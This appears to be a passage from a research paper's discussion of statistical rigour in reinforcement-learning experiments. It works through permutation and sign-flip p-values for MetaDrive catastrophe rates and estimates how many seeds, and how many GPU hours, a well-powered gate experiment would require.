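Other tests can give lower p-values with three seeds, but only by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs, which six numbers can't confirm. An ablation with many components needs even more seeds. If an experimenter tests eight components and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by eight to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm, each p-value has to be below about 0.006. Comparing four runs with four others would not be enough, because even perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.014.

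The same reasoning applies to the MetaDrive results. On the easiest setting, the evidence of harm is not solid, even though the 95% interval excludes zero, because that interval comes from resampling only three runs per method. The runs had catastrophe rates of 10%, 12% and 20% for the baseline and 20%, 28% and 50% for the full method. Because of the tie at 20%, two of the 20 ways to divide the six runs into groups of three are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.10. On the hardest setting there are ten pairs of runs with matching seeds. If the method made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either side. Of the 1,024 possible patterns, 35 show an average improvement at least as large as the observed one, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.034. That is reasonable evidence of an improvement, though the two-sided value is about 0.07.

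An experiment can have enough seeds to make a low p-value possible but too few to make one likely. In the gate experiment, training costs had a standard deviation of about 14 between seeds. If the gate really lowers the cost by 9.7, an experimenter would need about 25 seeds per version for an 80% chance of a one-sided p-value below 0.05. Each run took about 23 hours, so the 50 runs would take around 1,150 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4,222 hours of training for the whole study.
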